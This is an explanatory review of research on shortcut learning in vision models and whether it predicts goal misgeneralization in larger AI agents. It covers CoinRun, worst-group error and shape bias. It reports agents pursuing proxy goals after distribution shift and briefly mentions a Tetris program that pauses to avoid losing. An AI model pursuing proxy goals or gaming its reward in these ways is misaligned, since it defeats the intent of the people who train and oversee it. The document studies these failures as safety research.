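# What scale trends in visual shortcut reliance suggest about goal misgeneralization in larger models

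## The argument from visual shortcuts to learned goals

An image classifier is a program that learns from human-labelled examples to name what a picture shows. If almost every cow in those examples stands in a meadow, the program can score well by detecting grass, and it may then fail on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups such failures under the name shortcut learning. It also describes the reverse case, in which a network may label a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

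Something similar can happen to an agent, a program that learns by trial and error to act in an environment, guided by a numerical reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. Running to the right therefore brought as much reward as seeking the coin. When they moved the coin after training, the agent still ran to the right and generally ignored the coin.

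Some researchers argue that if larger vision models only replace one shortcut with another, the goals that larger models learn may also fail under new conditions. Others point out that vision models trained on broad data have become more robust, and they expect broad data to correct learned goals as well. Both inferences take several steps, and the two sides often use the same words for different things.

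### Shortcuts, goals and two other ways to fail

A cue is any property of an input that a model can use to choose its output, such as shape, texture or background. A core feature is a cue that defines the correct answer and stays valid when conditions change. A shortcut, which many papers call a spurious feature, is a cue that predicts the answer in training but does not define it. For example, grass is a shortcut for "cow" when the cows in the training images stand on grass. A shortcut does no harm until there is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and use. Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because researchers usually test on a random, held-out part of the same data, where the cows also stand on grass.

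Geirhos and colleagues showed the problem with a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the shape. At least three rules fit the training images: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The images don't determine which rule is right, though people assume it is shape. Which rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of its architecture and training method to favor some solutions over others. This network was fully connected and learned location. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken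 that shortcut.

For agents, the corresponding failure is goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define this as occurring when, after a shift, a model still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead of the intended one. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well, and they count a task as one of its goals if it does the task well without tuning. This definition does not require the model to represent a goal or to have desires.

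Their main example shows the difference between goal misgeneralization and capability misgeneralization. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know beforehand, and in training it often had a partner that visited them correctly. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is capability misgeneralization, in which the system fails because it no longer acts competently. When they instead swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent crossed the obstacles as well as before, but it followed the partner and was penalized repeatedly. It did much worse than an agent that moved at random, even though it could observe the penalties.

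The reward in that example was always correct, since the agent earned it only for visiting the right sphere. A faulty reward is a different problem. Geirhos and colleagues mention a Tetris program that learned to pause the game so that it never lost, because the score itself favoured the wrong behaviour. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback given in training is correct but fits more than one goal. A proxy goal, such as "run to the right", is an unintended goal that earns the same or nearly the same reward as the intended one in training but leads to different behaviour in other situations.

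### The argument in four steps

With these terms the pessimistic argument is short.

1. Training cannot tell a core feature from a shortcut that fits the examples equally well.
2. Larger models change which cues they use, but they do not cease to use shortcuts.
3. The same kind of training selects goals.
4. Larger models may therefore competently pursue proxy goals under new conditions.

The opening premise is close to a truism when the fit is exactly equal. It is more interesting when a few examples distinguish the two. Most training follows empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average loss on a fixed set of examples, so a handful of cows on beaches has little effect on that average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a version of this for goals. A situation is distinguishing if some behaviour that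 is best for the proxy goal scores clearly below the best possible on the true goal. Suppose α is the share of such situations in training, and the total reward for an episode ranges from 0 to 1. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing situation and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α.

Real training stops at a policy within some tolerance ε of optimal. So whenever α ≤ ε, a policy that ignores the true goal is good enough to pass. Suppose distinguishing situations make up a share β of actual use, and this policy falls short by more than C in each of them. Its average shortfall in use is then more than βC. With the invented values α = 0.001, ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, training would accept a policy whose average shortfall in use is more than 0.45 on the scale from 0 to 1. The theorem proves that such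 a policy exists among the acceptable ones. How often training will find it depends on inductive bias, which the proof leaves out.

The argument's main empirical claim is that larger models still depend on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude, because large and varied collections still contain systematic biases. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models might keep using shortcuts because a network can favour a cue that is easy to extract over one that indicates the answer more reliably. In the paper's experiments, deeper networks did this more. Some large models have improved, however, and rely on shape more than their predecessors did. A pessimist would say that a model that has stopped using texture may still use the background, or some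 subtler cue that nobody has tested for. That may be true, but it is nearly impossible to refute in this form. To support the claim, researchers have to name a cue and measure how much a larger model still depends on it.

The argument from visual shortcuts to goals depends on training selecting both in similar ways. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, note that a model's goals come from an optimizer rather than from the model's own choice. The optimizer adjusts the model towards low training loss, and its biases include one towards simple solutions. A model may understand what its developers want without adopting it as a goal. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they use simpler features or because they are achieved more often along the way.

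Researchers who compare shortcut learning to goal misgeneralization disagree about how similar the two are. Shah and colleagues accept that image classifiers can show goal misgeneralization. One of their examples is a classifier trained to distinguish wolves from huskies on pictures in which only the wolves had snow around them, and they describe its unintended goal as detecting snow. Langosco and colleagues are more reserved, because it is hard to separate a classifier's capabilities from a goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the two phenomena similar, but place the shortcut in the reward function that a policy seems to follow, not in the policy itself.

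Greater size could worsen goal misgeneralization by making a model better at pursuing a wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that estimates the reward that outcome will bring. If the reward estimate has a systematic error, better predictions only make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome. Broader training can also contribute. Langosco and colleagues list two preconditions for goal misgeneralization: a proxy that diverges from the intended goal under distribution shift, and a training environment diverse enough to produce robust skills. An agent with narrow training tends to memorize sequences of actions, which fail elsewhere. So some of the diversity that makes an agent competent also lets it pursue a wrong goal competently.

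### The reply from broad data

Shortcuts such as using grass to recognize cows are accidents of how someone collected the pictures. If the collection also includes cows in barns, on roads, in snow and in children's drawings, a grass detector starts to make errors that training can correct. As the collection widens, fewer cues hold everywhere, and the core feature is among those that do. A model that keeps the shortcut must also learn an exception for every kind of scene in which it fails, so at some point the core feature becomes the simpler rule.

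This requires only data in which the wrong cues fail often enough to matter, even if the training method has no information about which cue people had in mind. The mathematics of Abdel Sadek and colleagues allows for this, because a policy that ignores the true goal in every distinguishing situation is no longer nearly optimal once those situations are common enough and mistakes in them lose enough reward.

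There is evidence for this side too, much of it from the papers that warned about shortcuts and goal misgeneralization. Geirhos and colleagues report that varying colour, size, texture and lighting helps a great deal when robots move from a simulator to the real world. Shah and colleagues write that larger models, more training data and more computation often improve robustness. Like Langosco and colleagues before them, they also found that varying the coin's position in training largely corrects the CoinRun agent's behaviour. On this view, a proxy goal is one more accidental correlation, and the varied training that taught vision models to recognize a cow in any setting should also teach agents the goal that the designers intended.

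But the breadth has to be of the right kind. The CoinRun agent trained on levels with many different layouts and obstacles and still learned the wrong goal, because the coin was always in the same place. Langosco and colleagues concluded that preventing the failure takes "diversity of a different sort". Designers would have to anticipate which sort. Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can fully do this, because designers often fail at it even in image classification and many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. They give the hypothetical example of an assistant that learns to arrange a user's social life before a pandemic and keeps booking restaurants during one.

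Ngo and colleagues describe a correlation that a wider range of tasks might not remove. Such a range would remove many accidental correlations between reward and features of the environment, but many real tasks require resources, so a broad set of tasks could repeatedly reward gathering them. Adding more tasks of that kind might strengthen the proxy. The feedback also needs to be correct in the rare situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but concede that in practice a reward function may be wrong in those situations.

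### Three meanings of scale and two kinds of shift

Much of the disagreement is less direct than it looks, because "scale" can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of data, or the breadth of data. Adding a million more pictures of cows in meadows increases the amount of data but hardly increases its breadth. Training a bigger network on the original pictures adds parameters but provides no new evidence about which cue is right.

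The pessimistic findings so far concern parameter count and the amount of data. Hermann and colleagues made their networks deeper while holding the dataset fixed, and Geirhos and colleagues wrote about datasets that grow only in size. The optimistic reply concerns the breadth of the data. Both could be correct, because a deeper network may rely more on an easy cue when the data is fixed, and a change in the data may still make that cue useless. Comparisons between released models seldom settle the question, since developers tend to increase parameter count, data amount and data breadth together.

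Shifts should be divided similarly, into new combinations and new values. In a new combination, familiar factors appear in a pairing that was absent from training. Examples are a cow on a beach, if the model has seen both cows and beaches, and a coin in the middle of a level. In a new value, a single factor takes a value that never occurred in training, as with the upside-down view, the partner that leads the agent astray, or the pandemic. Broad data addresses new combinations by breaking up the old pairings, and from many such examples a model may learn that background and animal vary independently. Broad data has no equally direct remedy for new values. Including some of them in training makes those familiar, but doesn't necessarily make the model better at handling the ones that remain new.

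People who cite robustness gains often mean new combinations, or conditions that the broad training data already covered. Concerns about advanced agents more often involve new values, since a capable system may encounter or create circumstances that no training set could include.

### What each side must show

The pessimist needs more than a list of shortcuts in large models. They must show that models still depend on a shortcut as the training data broadens, and not only as parameters grow on fixed data. They must also connect the shortcut to a goal, by showing that agents acquire proxy goals for the same reasons that classifiers acquire shortcuts, and that these agents still act competently after a distribution shift. If larger models failed because they became confused, that would be a capability failure, and the fourth step would not follow.

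The optimist has to show that robustness extends past the conditions the broad data happened to cover, that those data include situations where the proxy and the intended goal diverge and give correct feedback there, and that the gain carries over from labelling pictures to choosing what to pursue. Higher average accuracy on harder photographs bears only on the first requirement.

Shah and colleagues did not claim to know how goal misgeneralization changes with scale, and listed this among the questions they hoped others would study. They also hoped someone would estimate what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause goal misgeneralization when they vary. They noted that many of their own examples were built to produce the failure, and so give little information about how likely it is in practice.

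## Why a larger model may keep a shortcut: theory and controlled training

A larger network can represent more complicated rules, so it could in principle learn the core feature and every exception to it. It may still keep the shortcut if the training data lack the information needed to distinguish the shortcut from the core feature, because extra parameters don't supply that information. It may also keep the shortcut if only a minority of examples contain that information, because a large network may fit those examples one by one without changing its general rule.

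### When the deciding variable is missing from the data

Suppose a model sees only what people wear and has to predict whether they will buy ice cream. On sunny days 90% of the people in shorts buy one, and on cloudy days 25% do. The data contain no record of the weather. Write X = 1 for wearing shorts, Y = 1 for buying ice cream and Z = 1 for sun. The best prediction for someone in shorts is then

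P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9 × P(Z=1 | X=1) + 0.25 × P(Z=0 | X=1).

This comes to 0.77 if 80% of the shorts-wearing cases are sunny, but 0.38 if only 20% are. A model that learned 0.77 in a sunny town will predict about twice as many sales as it should in a cloudy one.

The weight in this formula is the chance of sun given shorts. Some versions of the argument use the overall chance of sun instead, which is correct only if people wear shorts equally often in all weather. In a town where half of all days are sunny and people wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of cloudy ones, 80% of the shorts-wearing cases are sunny. The right prediction there is 0.77, but using the overall chance of sun would give 0.575. The argument still holds after this correction, because the chance of sun given shorts also differs from place to place.

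Broader data don't solve the problem. If a developer pools equal numbers of shorts-wearers from the sunny town and the cloudy one, the model learns 0.575, which is too low for one town and too high for the other. More examples only bring its estimate closer to 0.575. Adding data from the place where the model will be used moves the estimate towards the right figure, but the estimate reaches that figure only if the whole training set has the same share of sunny cases as that place. ERM can learn a separate figure for each town only if the data include a label naming the town or some substitute for it.

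Some researchers conclude from this that scaling up ordinary training on fixed datasets will leave models with unreliable correlations. The shift in the example is milder than a new combination or a new value, because sun, cloud and shorts all occurred together in training and only their proportions changed. The argument therefore challenges the view that breadth alone is enough. But the model in the example already makes the best prediction possible from clothing alone. It hasn't ignored a better cue, and a network of any size would make the same prediction. The argument explains why a larger model might fail to improve, but gives no reason to expect it to get worse.

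The difficulty grows when somebody uses the predictions to choose actions. A shopkeeper who sees that 77% of people in shorts buy ice cream might start giving shorts away, but this would not change the weather. The relevant quantity is P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), the share of people who would buy ice cream if someone made them all wear shorts. If weather is the only common cause of shorts and ice cream, the correct weight is the overall chance of sun, which gives 0.575 in the town with sun on half its days. The share might well be the same if everyone wore long trousers, or slightly larger, since people in shorts are cooler. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, an essay that is otherwise hopeful about scaling, makes a similar point about language models. They learn to predict a fixed collection of text but later have to interact with users and the world, where they need to understand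 the effects of their own actions.

The shopkeeper's mistake is a failure of capability, because the shopkeeper still aims to sell ice cream but the plan doesn't work. It would be goal misgeneralization if a system learned to pursue wearing shorts, because that went with reward in training, and then pursued it skilfully where it no longer led to sales. Proponents of the argument expect that both can happen. One critic replied that the problem mostly concerns capability, and that even a superintelligent system will sometimes misgeneralize, but that this is a minor danger compared with the other ways it could cause a catastrophe. The proponents think that a truly general system would, almost by definition, not be confused about causes in this way, but they claim that scaling up training on fixed data may fail to produce one. They add that many powerful capabilities may not require a proper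 grasp of causes, so commercial research could leave the flaw in place.

### Whether a model can recover the missing variable

The example works because clothing is the model's only input. Critics point out that large models receive much more information, and that a deep network can infer a hidden variable from its effects on other variables. Suppose the data also show whether a person carries sunscreen, which 90% of shorts-wearers do in sun and 5% do under cloud. For a person with both shorts and sunscreen, the best prediction is 0.89 in the sunny town and 0.78 in the cloudy one, so the gap between the towns shrinks from 0.39 to 0.11. With enough such clues, the gap would almost vanish, and the model would have inferred the weather without any weather labels.

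Text offers many traces of this kind. A language model often can't see which website a passage comes from, but some passages reveal it, and a model could learn from those to guess the source of the others. The proponents answer that a model trained on static data can form hypotheses about hidden variables but can't find out which are correct unless it has labels or can intervene. The two sides also disagree about Gregor Mendel, who inferred hereditary factors that he could neither see nor alter. The critic argues that his work shows one can discover a hidden cause without being able to manipulate it. The proponents reply that Mendel needed to intervene to make the discovery.

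The critics are more convincing about prediction. A model can predict well in both towns without certainty about the weather, because a good estimate removes most of the error. The proponents' objection is stronger when it comes to action. Working out what giving away shorts would do requires knowing that weather causes both the clothing and the purchases, and the same static data could fit several other causal explanations.

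A model might get that knowledge from reading. Its training text includes explanations that correlation is not causation, and many specific facts, such as that the moon causes tides. People also learn most of their science from books rather than from their own experiments. The proponents agree that a model will learn to imitate such writing, and that this takes some causal reasoning. They doubt that it will learn these ideas robustly with a reasonable amount of scaling, and they consider it an open question when a model applies knowledge it has only seen stated.

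Another reply is that as models grow and compress more, they should discard many shallow patterns in favour of the true causes, which explain more at once. Training rewards a model for predicting a large amount of data with limited resources, and a shallow pattern such as "shorts, therefore ice cream" explains little. The proponents call such views speculative but don't dismiss them. If the weather is hidden, though, shorts carry information about it, and a model that ignored them would predict worse. This suggests that compression favours dropping the shortcut only when something else in the data supplies the same information. Even then, another participant in the debate suggested, a model may learn the causal account and still keep the correlation.

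Developers could also continue training a model on data from the setting where they use it. The proponents expect the model to learn that setting's correlations, so that it performs well there but fails again after the next change. However, retraining only a network's last layer is sometimes enough to make it use a core feature it had already learned.

One critic thought the discussion had skipped an easier problem. Models trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) often learn a shortcut even when the training set contains clear counterexamples, and researchers can study that case in the laboratory.

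### How a large model can memorize the exceptions

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) used two image datasets. Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The task was to tell blond hair from other hair, and the shortcut was gender, because few of the blond people were men. Each dataset has four groups, one for every pairing of label and shortcut, and worst-group error is the highest error rate among them.

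The team reweighted the examples in its main experiments instead of using plain ERM. It divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so that all four groups counted equally. Each waterbird on land therefore counted for much more than each waterbird on water. The method requires labeling the groups in advance.

The team then varied model size. On CelebA it trained a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest version had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As the width increased, training error fell to zero, but worst-group test error rose to over 60%. On Waterbirds the team ran each picture through a fixed, pretrained network and trained a simple classifier on up to 10,000 random combinations of the resulting features. The lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, came from a classifier with 90 combinations. Classifiers large enough to make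 no training errors had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%. On both datasets the average error improved with size, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the larger model.

Large models did worst on the rarest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they had classified every training image in those groups correctly. Sagawa and colleagues describe this as memorization. The network applies the shortcut in general and fits each exception using accidental details of that image, which don't help it classify new images of blond men or waterbirds on land. A small model lacks the capacity to do this. Under reweighting, if it relied on the background, its errors on the rare groups would add heavily to its training loss, so it has to find a rule that works for all four groups.

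A large model could also use the core feature and memorize whatever that feature gets wrong. To see why it might not, the team built artificial data with 3,000 training points, 90% of them in the majority groups, where shortcut and label agree. Each input had 100 noisy measurements of the label and 100 much less noisy measurements of the shortcut. A rough count shows how the choice works out:

- A model that averages the shortcut measurements reads the shortcut almost perfectly. It is wrong on the 300 minority points and has to memorize those.
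- A model that averages the core measurements is wrong wherever the noise outweighs the signal. That happens for about 16% of all points, or roughly 480.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours solutions that memorize less. Relying on the shortcut leaves fewer points to memorize, even though the shortcut is wrong about every minority point. In their simulation, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at around 55%. When they replaced the shortcut measurements with uninformative noise, increasing model size no longer did harm.

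The number of points a model must memorize depends on two properties of the data. The first is the fraction of points in the majority groups. If it is only half, a model that uses the shortcut must memorize 1,500 points, while one that uses the core feature must still memorize about 480. In the simulation with balanced groups, large models had a lower worst-group error than all the small ones. The second property is the spurious-to-core information ratio, which is the variance of the noise in the core feature divided by the variance of the noise in the shortcut. This ratio was 100 in the standard simulation. At a ratio of 1, with 90% of points in the majority groups, using the shortcut would leave about 680 points to memorize, again more than using the core feature. In the simulations, large models did worse than small ones only when the ratio was 1 or above.

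The team proved a version of this for a linear classifier with one core feature, one shortcut and N extra noise features. When N is large, each training point has a nearly unique pattern of noise, so the classifier can fit that point without affecting its other predictions. Among all the classifiers that fit the training data, training tends towards the one with the smallest weights, and every memorized point adds to the weights. Let n be the number of training points, n_min the number in the minority and σ² the size of the noise patterns. With positive constants c₁, c₂ and c₃, there is a classifier that ignores the core feature and satisfies

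‖w‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂ · n_min / σ²,

while every classifier that ignores the shortcut satisfies

‖w‖² ≥ c₃ · n / σ².

The amount a classifier must memorize thus grows with the number of exceptions if it uses the shortcut, and with the size of the whole dataset if it uses the core feature. The theorem also covers classifiers that mix the two cues. If there is at most one minority point for every 2,000 majority points, and the shortcut is precise enough, a sufficiently large classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. Given unlimited data, a reweighted classifier without the noise features has a worst-group error below one quarter. The theorem requires an extreme imbalance, but the simulations produced the same pattern with one exception in ten.

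### Where the effect of size disappears

When Sagawa and colleagues used plain ERM, without reweighting, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds, whatever the model's size. Large models trained with reweighting had similar error, so they had lost the benefit of the correction and did roughly as badly as under ordinary training. In theory, this happens because once a linear classifier can fit every training point, the weights on the points no longer affect which solution training approaches.

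Balancing the groups can reverse the effect. Discarding images at random from the larger groups until all four were the same size left 3.4% of the CelebA training set, and on this subset larger models did better both on average and in the worst group. A large network reached a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best small network trained on the full set with reweighting, and their average errors were almost equal. Discarding images helped more than giving the rare ones extra weight because it made the shortcut useless, whereas a large model trained with reweighting could still use it as easily as before.

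A strong penalty on large weights also helped, because it kept the reweighted models from fitting every training image. With this penalty, larger models seemed to do better than small ones on Waterbirds, but a small model still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA.

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) examined the case in which nobody knows the groups and developers use plain ERM, which Sagawa and colleagues had mostly set aside. They tested several families of image networks and the language model BERT, changing depth and width separately. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on a different dataset. Besides Waterbirds and two CelebA tasks, they used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must judge how one sentence relates to the other.

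Larger models did not have a higher worst-group error in these tests. Pretrained models steadily improved with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. On the CelebA tasks, size made no significant difference even with pretraining. Networks that started from random weights did not get better or worse with size.

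Pham and colleagues call their findings complementary to the earlier ones, and the two papers agree where they overlap. Both found that plain ERM left large errors in the rare groups, and when Pham and colleagues repeated the random-feature experiment on Waterbirds, worst-group error stayed near 50% with more than 1,000 features. But their results count against any general claim that larger networks rely more on shortcuts. They also give little support to the claim that increasing size solves the problem, because networks trained from scratch did not improve with size.

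The improvement appeared only in pretrained networks. This may be because a larger network retains more from pretraining, including features of birds that don't depend on the background. If so, the extra parameters helped by making better use of broader data. Pham and colleagues did not test this and left the role of pretraining to later work.

### Cues that are easy to extract

In the memorization account, a large model prefers the shortcut because the shortcut is less noisy than the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be the usual reason, since a core feature may be perfectly reliable but harder to compute. Hermann and colleagues studied that possibility by separating a cue's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it).

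They generated inputs from two hidden quantities, a core feature that indicated the label 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal. They then compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier, which also gives the shortcut some weight when it carries information. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance on the shortcut beyond that optimal amount, on a scale from −1 to 1.

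Fully connected networks showed a clear bias toward the shortcut when it was right 85% of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong as the core feature's. This bias grew with depth. Linear networks, whose units only add and multiply by constants, had much less bias than networks with ordinary nonlinear units.

A theoretical analysis points the same way. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues approximated how strongly its predictions depend on each cue. If the units are linear, availability has no effect. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the network depends more on the shortcut when

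a_s · μ_s > a_c · μ_c,

where a is the strength of a cue's signal, μ is a number that rises with its predictivity, and the subscripts stand for shortcut and core. For predictivities of 85% and 90%, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28. The shortcut then wins as soon as its signal is about 1.24 times as strong. If both cues are equally reliable, the more available one always wins. The analysis explains why nonlinear networks have this bias at all, but it covers a single hidden layer and therefore doesn't explain the effect of depth.

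In photographs, the background is usually more available than the object because it fills more of the frame. Hermann and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on images of a circle and a square, and the network favoured the larger shape even when that shape's colour was the less reliable guide to the label. On Waterbirds images, the same kind of network used the background more than its predictive value justified. It recognized birds on misleading backgrounds more accurately when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, behaved similarly.

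These photographic tests did not vary depth, but Pham and colleagues did so on real images and found no increase in worst-group error. The two studies used different networks and measured different things, so both results may be correct. Still, results from artificial vectors are weak evidence that deeper image models generally rely more on shortcuts. The finding about availability is better supported, since it appeared in the theory, in artificial data and in photographs.

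### When the model meets the shortcut

Large models are usually trained on a broad dataset first, then fine-tuned on a narrower one. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model on an unreliable cue early makes it rely on that cue less later. They laid an artificial texture over each image and controlled how often the texture matched the image's class. In conflict tests, the texture indicated one class and the object another.

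One set of experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained only a simple classifier on top of image representations from several networks, including two with broad pretraining. When the texture matched the class in 10% of training examples, which is chance level, the classifiers recognized the object in 56.9% of images where object and texture conflicted. At 75%, they recognized it in 44.9%. When the texture always matched, the training labels gave no indication of which cue to use. Accuracy on the conflicting images then fell to 11.4%, and the classifiers named the texture's class in 85.5% of them. Most of the drop came between 75% and 100%, so having a quarter of the training examples contradict the shortcut preserved much of the correct behaviour.

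Adding variety to the training images, such as by blurring or otherwise degrading them, does little good if the shortcut stays reliable. When texture still predicted the class, classifiers trained on degraded images recognized only 5.6% of the objects in conflict tests. Weaker general skill does not fully explain this result, because one pretrained network scored about 89% on ordinary tests whether it was trained on degraded images or on clear images whose texture matched the class half of the time. Its accuracy on conflict images was 3.7% after training on the degraded images and 72.5% after training on the clear ones.

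The team also trained two whole networks from scratch. After early training on images whose texture predicted the class no better than chance, the networks recognized the object in 30.5% of conflict images and followed the texture in 6.8%. The team then fine-tuned them on images whose texture strongly predicted the class. After one pass through these data, the networks recognized the object in 4.7% of conflict images and followed the texture in 82.7%. After 48 passes, they always followed the texture. Park and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep the shortcut unreliable throughout training, because early exposure to unreliable textures gives no lasting protection.

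This is a problem for the reply that appeals to broad data, at least if a model learns broadly and then specializes on a narrow task. But the networks trained from scratch were small, and their early training data, CIFAR-10 images with overlaid textures, was far narrower than web-scale pretraining data. The study also did not vary model size, so it doesn't show whether a larger network would lose what it had learned more slowly.

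A comparison between a large transformer and a small convolutional network could also show a change in shortcut use that comes from architecture rather than size. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, trained models on images with a small white square in a different place for each class, then tested them without it. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, lost the most accuracy, and convolutional networks lost the least. In the digit experiments of Park and colleagues, however, a small patch-based network was less susceptible to the texture shortcut than a small convolutional one. The kind of cue may explain the difference. Only the white square's position indicates the class, and convolutional networks represent position less directly, whereas texture is a local pattern that their filters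 detect well.

Suhail and Sethi also found that networks trained with higher learning rates, which change the network in larger steps, relied more on the square. Developers often adjust the learning rate along with model size, so this difference can also be mistaken for an effect of scale.

### What small controlled models leave open about web-scale ones

Controlled training lets researchers add a cue to the training data, set how reliable it is, and change one thing at a time. They can't do this with a finished model trained on billions of web images. But some of the mechanisms found this way may depend on conditions that large-scale training doesn't share.

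The memorization account, for instance, applies to models that fit every training example, usually after many passes over a small dataset. A model trained on a large, varied dataset may see each item only a few times and never come close to perfect predictions. It then can't memorize every exception and may have to learn a rule that covers them. The account applies again when a developer fine-tunes that model on a few thousand examples, which a large network can memorize easily.

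In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, the direction of the size effect depended on the majority fraction and on how noisy each cue was. Both are easy to compute for a dataset with one known shortcut and four labelled groups. Web data contain an unknown number of overlapping shortcuts, each with its own share of exceptions, and developers seldom have labels for them. A larger model might give up one shortcut because many examples contradict it and keep another because almost none do. Averages from Waterbirds and CelebA can't predict the balance between shortcuts given up and shortcuts kept.

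Most of these experiments also changed only one kind of scale. Sagawa et al., Pham et al. and Hermann et al. increased the number of parameters while holding the main dataset fixed, and Park et al. changed the reliability of a cue while holding model size fixed. The simulations in which Sagawa et al. varied both model size and group balance are the closest to web-scale development, where every kind of scale grows at once. In them, increasing model size hurt performance on some datasets and helped on others. To extend either trend to a model thousands of times larger, we would need to know how often its training data contradict a given shortcut and whether the model can extract the core feature that should replace it.

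## Which visual cues large pretrained models use

According to the pessimistic argument, scale only redistributes reliance on shortcuts, so larger models should depend less on one shortcut and more on another. If scale instead reduces reliance, larger models should depend less on some shortcuts and no more on the rest. Distinguishing these possibilities requires measuring several cues in the same models, and most studies have measured only one.

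Many tests of large pretrained models use CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learns to match images from the web with their captions. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a cow", and picking the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training on the specific classes. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation, with versions trained on public web datasets such as LAION and DataComp. The names of these models give their size and patch width. For example, ViT-L/14 is a "large" vision transformer that cuts the image into patches 14 pixels wide. The sizes in this section, from smallest to largest, are S, B, L, H and bigG.

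### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues introduced the standard test of shape and texture in 2018, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*. They used a style-transfer program, which takes two photographs and produces a third with the layout of one and the surface statistics of the other. The result might have the outline of a bear and the texture of a clock. The test set has 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, made from 160 shape sources and 48 texture sources in 16 classes. Let n_s be the number of images for which a model names the shape's class, and n_t the number for which it names the texture's class. Then

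shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

A model that names the shape 300 times and the texture 700 times has a shape bias of 30%. The calculation excludes the other 280 images, where the model names neither.

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reports the best-known result, a shape bias of 87% for the model ViT-22B. People score about 96%, and most earlier models scored 20–30%. On this measure, ViT-22B classified images mostly by shape rather than texture. But its training set was also very large, at about four billion images, so the result doesn't separate the effect of parameter count from the effect of data.

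Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 models trained in other ways. The CLIP models had a stronger shape bias as a group, including those built on convolutional networks. But larger CLIP models did not always have a stronger shape bias than smaller ones. Of two models trained on the same 80 million LAION image-text pairs, ViT-L/14 had a shape bias of 54%, 9 points lower than the smaller ViT-B/32. Tu and colleagues conclude that size alone can't explain CLIP's shape bias, and they suspect it comes from learning to match images with text.

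ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 differ in patch width as well as size, and patch width alone can change shape bias. Beyer and colleagues found this with FlexiViT (2022), a single transformer that can run with patches of different widths. Larger patches raised its shape bias, mainly because it recognized fewer textures. The same seems to happen in CLIP. In another of Tu and colleagues' comparisons, ViT-B/32 had a shape bias of 57.5%, while ViT-B/16, which is in the same size class but uses finer patches, had 47.3%. That gap is about as large as the one between ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, so finer patches could account for ViT-L/14's lower score.

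Comparing models with the same patch width removes this problem. Among LAION models fine-tuned on ImageNet at the same resolution, the larger ViT-H/14 had a shape bias of 51% and ViT-L/14 had 47%. This difference is small and comes from one pair of models.

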